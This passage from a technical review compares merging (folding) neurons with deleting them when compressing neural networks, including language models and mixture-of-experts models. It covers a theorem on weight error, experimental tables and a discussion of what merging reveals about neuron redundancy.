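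The comparison with deletion doesn't show much either. Deletion's perplexity of 36,136 is worse than the 32,000 that comes from guessing evenly among the model's tokens, so almost any other method would have done better. But folding has an advantage when no suitable text is available. When Wanda used random Hungarian words to select what to remove, its perplexity rose from 8.22 to 13.98, slightly worse than folding's.

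### Two projections of the same weights

*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts deletion and folding into the same mathematical form. Both methods replace W with CW. When neurons are deleted, C has a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that stays and zeros everywhere else, so it sets the deleted neurons' rows to zero. Folding replaces rows with averages.

Their theorem compares how far each method moves the weights. Suppose that deletion removes n neurons with incoming weights w₁, …, wₙ and keeps k others. Its squared error is the sum of the squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖². Now put the n neurons into one cluster with mean μ and leave the other k alone. The squared error becomes

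Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − μ‖² = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² − n‖μ‖²

This is never larger than the error from deletion. The best clustering into k + 1 groups does at least as well, so the same is true of optimal folding.

However, the folded layer has k + 1 neurons and the pruned layer has k, a difference that Saukh and colleagues call a rank distance of one. The difference is usually tiny, such as 129 filters instead of 128, but the theorem fails without it. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons with incoming weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0), and both methods must reduce it to two. Deleting the third neuron gives a squared error of 0.01, while the best folding merges it with the first and gives an error of about 49.

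The theorem also concerns the best clustering, which is very hard to find for a large layer, so practical algorithms only approximate it. Wang and colleagues got better results with k-means than with hierarchical clustering. However, Morelli and Eckstein (2026), in *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks*, report that the standard k-means algorithm does badly in the settings they studied and that hierarchical clustering comes closer to the optimum.

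### Whether the theorem needs copies

The proof does not require any two neurons to be alike. It holds for random weights, and even for weight vectors that are all perpendicular to one another, so the theorem is not evidence that trained networks contain duplicate neurons.

Comparing the two methods at exactly the same size is more informative. Suppose a layer has m neurons whose weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Deleting all but k of them gives a squared error of m − k. Folding them into k clusters gives the same error, because a cluster of N such vectors has an error of N − 1. If the vectors within each cluster instead have a mean cosine similarity of s, the error from folding is

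(m − k)(1 − s)

With s = 0.2, folding has a 20% smaller error than deletion, although vectors with that similarity are 78° apart. When the vectors are equally long, folding beats deletion at equal size only if they are somewhat similar, but they need not be near-copies.

Folding is also harder to distinguish from deletion when weight vectors differ in length. Very short vectors are all close to zero, and therefore to each other, whatever their directions. Folding tends to put them in one cluster with a mean close to zero, which amounts to deleting them.

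Saukh and colleagues measured the weight error for deletion and folding at equal size in ResNet-18s and vision transformers. In nearly all layers, switching from deletion to folding reduced the error 10 to 100 times as much as keeping one more neuron did. This suggests that the trained weights have real similarities, since the rows of a wide untrained layer are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. But the switch affects every merged neuron, so many weak similarities could produce the whole gain. Folding untrained networks the same way would provide a baseline.

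A smaller weight error also doesn't guarantee a better network. Saukh and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the weight error. Under this assumption, the upper bound on the increase in loss is smaller for folding than for deletion, but folding can still increase the loss more.

### More than 1,000 networks

Saukh and colleagues tested how often folding works better than deletion in practice, using 1,114 image networks trained with many different settings. These were 842 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and 72 CLIP models adapted to ImageNet. Folding and deletion left networks of the same size. For the convolutional networks, activation statistics were recomputed after both methods, which makes the comparison fairer than if only the folded networks had been repaired.

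Folding was usually more accurate than deletion, especially when a large share of each layer was removed. It remained more accurate after one to five passes of further training. Kim and colleagues had found that merging and deletion ended up about equal after retraining, and longer training might have eliminated the difference here too.

The lead depended on how the networks had been trained:

- With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it shrank at very high learning rates and sometimes reversed. It also disappeared at extremely low rates, where both methods did badly.
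- With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it was smaller.
- Random changes to the training images narrowed it in the ResNets but widened it in the vision transformers.
- A light penalty on the absolute weights helped deletion when only a few filters had to go.

Saukh and colleagues link the reversals to sharpness, which is how much small changes to the weights can raise the loss. In the ResNet-18s trained with Adam, at 40% compression, the difference in sharpness between the folded and pruned networks correlated at −0.93 with the difference in accuracy. A smaller weight error does little to preserve accuracy if the network is extremely sensitive to changes in the direction of that error.

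They also trained 36 small language models, half with 60 million parameters and half with 130 million, and compressed only the feed-forward layers. The table gives the number of models, out of six in each row, for which folding gave a lower perplexity than deletion:

| Parameters | Highest learning rate | 20% of neurons removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.001 | 4 | 3 |
| 60 million | 0.005 | 6 | 6 |
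| 60 million | 0.01 | 6 | 6 |
| 130 million | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |
| 130 million | 0.005 | 6 | 6 |
| 130 million | 0.01 | 6 | 6 |

Folding beat deletion in 57 of the 72 comparisons, but many of its wins came from models that had trained badly. Eight of the 18 larger models had perplexities between 42 and 301 before any compression, and folding won every comparison on them. The other ten, which most resemble useful models, started between 22 and 25. Neither method was clearly better on these ten, where folding won six times when 20% of the neurons were removed and four times when half were removed.

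### Lost neurons and blurred neurons

Morelli and Eckstein offer a way to understand these mixed results. Deleting a neuron loses whatever it computed. Merging neurons that differ preserves part of what each computed, but less precisely, and can damage neurons that would otherwise have stayed intact. Clustering can merge neurons or leave one with no close neighbour in a cluster of its own. They call clustering "generalized pruning" because it allows neurons to be merged as well as removed.

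The researchers compared clustering with plain deletion and with a two-step method that first chooses which neurons to keep and then merges all the original neurons into them. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, clustering was clearly the most accurate. The results suggested that merging in the two-step method did more harm than deletion at some network sizes and less at others. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, both clustering and the two-step method beat deletion, and clustering was only slightly better than the two-step method.

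The amount of blurring also depends on how one builds the merged neuron. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) studied this in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*. Suppose two sigmoid neurons have weighted sums of 2.2 and 0 on some input. Their activations are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. A neuron with their average weights has a weighted sum of 1.1 and an activation of 0.75, which is too high.

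Their method works backwards from the activations. For each input, it averages the activations of the neurons in a cluster, giving more weight to neurons with larger outgoing weights, and applies the inverse of the sigmoid function to get a target for the weighted sum. An average of 0.7, for example, gives a target of 0.85. Least squares then finds the incoming weights and bias that come closest to the targets across many inputs.

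On MNIST, the most accurate combination used weights to form the clusters and activations to rebuild the neurons, and it was far better than deletion at strong compression. Random noise was good enough as input for rebuilding the neurons, but clusters based on responses to noise worked poorly. On Fashion-MNIST the differences were smaller, and averaging the weights did well at moderate compression.

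Rebuilding by regression improves on averaging the merged neurons' weights, which suggests that the neurons were not exact copies. If every cluster contained exact copies, averaging would already be exact.

A stricter rule comes from *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simplifying networks that stand in for chemical processes in planning problems. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron, so extra neurons can make a problem much slower to solve. A ReLU network also divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. Fewer regions make the problem easier.

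They merge two neurons only if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.99 and they are active on mostly the same inputs. They express one neuron's activation as a multiple of the other's plus a constant, then use the multiple to adjust the outgoing weights and the constant to adjust the next layer's biases. A correlation of 0.99 means each neuron accounts for 98% of the other's variance, so this rule comes much closer to detecting copies than folding does.

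Merging is only one step in their method, which also removes neurons that are almost never active and shifts the biases of others. In an example with random weights, the first removal of nearly inactive neurons reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75. Merging then reduced it to 65, and a final shift of biases reduced it to 44.

On a standard test function with two inputs, the simplified networks explained 98.8% of the variance in the correct outputs, compared with 86.4% for networks with a fifth of their neurons deleted. The two sets of networks differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. Networks trained from scratch at the same size as the networks with deleted neurons reached 99.9%. The smaller size was therefore sufficient for the task, and deletion failed because it damaged the solution the original network had learned.

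### Merging dimensions of the hidden state

*DOTResize* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) narrowed five larger language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, by merging dimensions of the hidden state rather than feed-forward neurons. The method first chooses which dimensions to keep. It then runs 128 passages of text through the model and measures the distance between the activations of every original dimension and every kept one. Using these distances, optimal transport distributes each original dimension across the kept ones, mostly to those with similar activations, while giving every kept dimension the same total share. The model needs no retraining.

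They compared this with deleting the dimensions that had the smallest activations. They also compared it with SliceGPT, which rotates the hidden state to its principal components and deletes those with the least variance. The table gives perplexities after each method removed 20% of the width:

| Model | Original | Deletion | Merging | SliceGPT | Rotation, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
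| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 29.33 | 16.57 | 11.25 | 10.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.81 | 12.72 | 9.74 | 6.92 | 7.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.32 | 15.68 | 10.08 | 6.76 | 6.98 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 5.74 | 36.78 | 16.78 | 8.11 | 7.96 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.46 | 14.07 | 11.07 | 7.67 | 7.71 |

Merging beat simple deletion in every model, but SliceGPT, which merges nothing, beat both. Merging after SliceGPT's rotation brought a clear gain only in the smaller Llama model. On five multiple-choice tests, this combination had a higher average score than SliceGPT in six of ten comparisons, with differences ranging from a gain of 11.7 points for Mistral NeMo to a loss of 4.1 points for the larger Llama.

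These results provide little evidence about copies, because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. The rotation therefore leaves no near-copies to merge, and any gain must have another source. Verma and colleagues also prove that, at each normalisation step, their method has the same effect as projecting the hidden state onto a space with fewer dimensions. It differs from SliceGPT in which directions it discards. Both methods exploit linear redundancy, or simply the fact that some directions matter little.

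### Merging experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. All the experts still take up memory, so developers have a strong incentive to reduce their number.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a method that applies hierarchical clustering to the experts' average outputs, then averages the weights in each cluster, counting experts that the router uses often more heavily. This resembles folding, but each merged unit contains many neurons. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) points out that most such methods overlook whether the neurons inside the experts are aligned.

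Merging two experts can fail just because their neurons are in different orders. Suppose expert A has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and expert B has the same neurons in the opposite order. If B's outgoing weights are reordered to match, the two experts compute the same function. But averaging their weights position by position gives two neurons that both have incoming weights (½, ½), so the merged expert can't distinguish one input from the other.

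Deletion avoids this problem, and it did much better in the most direct comparison. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested deletion and merging on two 30-billion-parameter models, using five tasks from a web-hosting company. They removed either 25% or 50% of the experts. Deletion was significantly better in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and merging was significantly better in two.

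The gap between deletion and merging was largest on generation tasks. When the number of experts in Qwen3-30B was cut by a quarter, the model kept 93.6% of its generation quality after deletion but only 62.5% after merging. On standard academic benchmarks, the two versions scored within a point of each other. Tests that show little harm from merging may therefore require too little of the model, as the multiple-choice tests did when Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the hidden state.

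According to *REAP the Experts* (2025), merging can also require quantising the weights again, which deletion does not. A newer method, *DPMA* (2026), learns whether to delete an expert, merge it, or discard its weights and pass its tokens to remaining experts.

This result shows only that averaging whole experts often reduces performance more than deleting some of them. Two experts could share many neurons and still merge badly because those neurons are in different positions or because their other neurons conflict.

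### What merging shows about large models

Verma and colleagues present their method as a response to the "redundant encoding of concepts" in large language models, citing Srinivas and Babu, Dalvi and colleagues, and the work on diffused redundancy. None of these studies counted neurons that encode the same concept in the kind of model Verma and colleagues compressed. The success of merging does not show how many there are either. Merging can beat deletion because it compensates for what it removes, because weak neurons end up in one cluster, or because small similarities add up across a layer.

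The damage folding does to a model is better evidence about redundancy than its advantage over deletion. If a fifth of a layer's neurons were near-duplicates of others, a good method could merge them with almost no loss in performance. Folding 20% of Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 5.12 to 17.46. Singh and Sajjad's count of correlated pairs in the same model was consistent with anywhere from under 1% to nearly all of its feed-forward neurons having a closely correlated partner. The folding result makes it unlikely that most of them have partners with nearly the same weights.

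The folding result does not rule out a smaller number of copies, or neurons that respond alike despite having different weights. Folding could also have missed copies with different outgoing weights, and the folded model was not repaired for variance collapse. A better test would merge only pairs of feed-forward neurons whose activations correlate above 0.99, as Plate and colleagues do. It would count how many of these pairs can be merged in a large language model before its predictions change, and compare that with the count for randomly chosen pairs.
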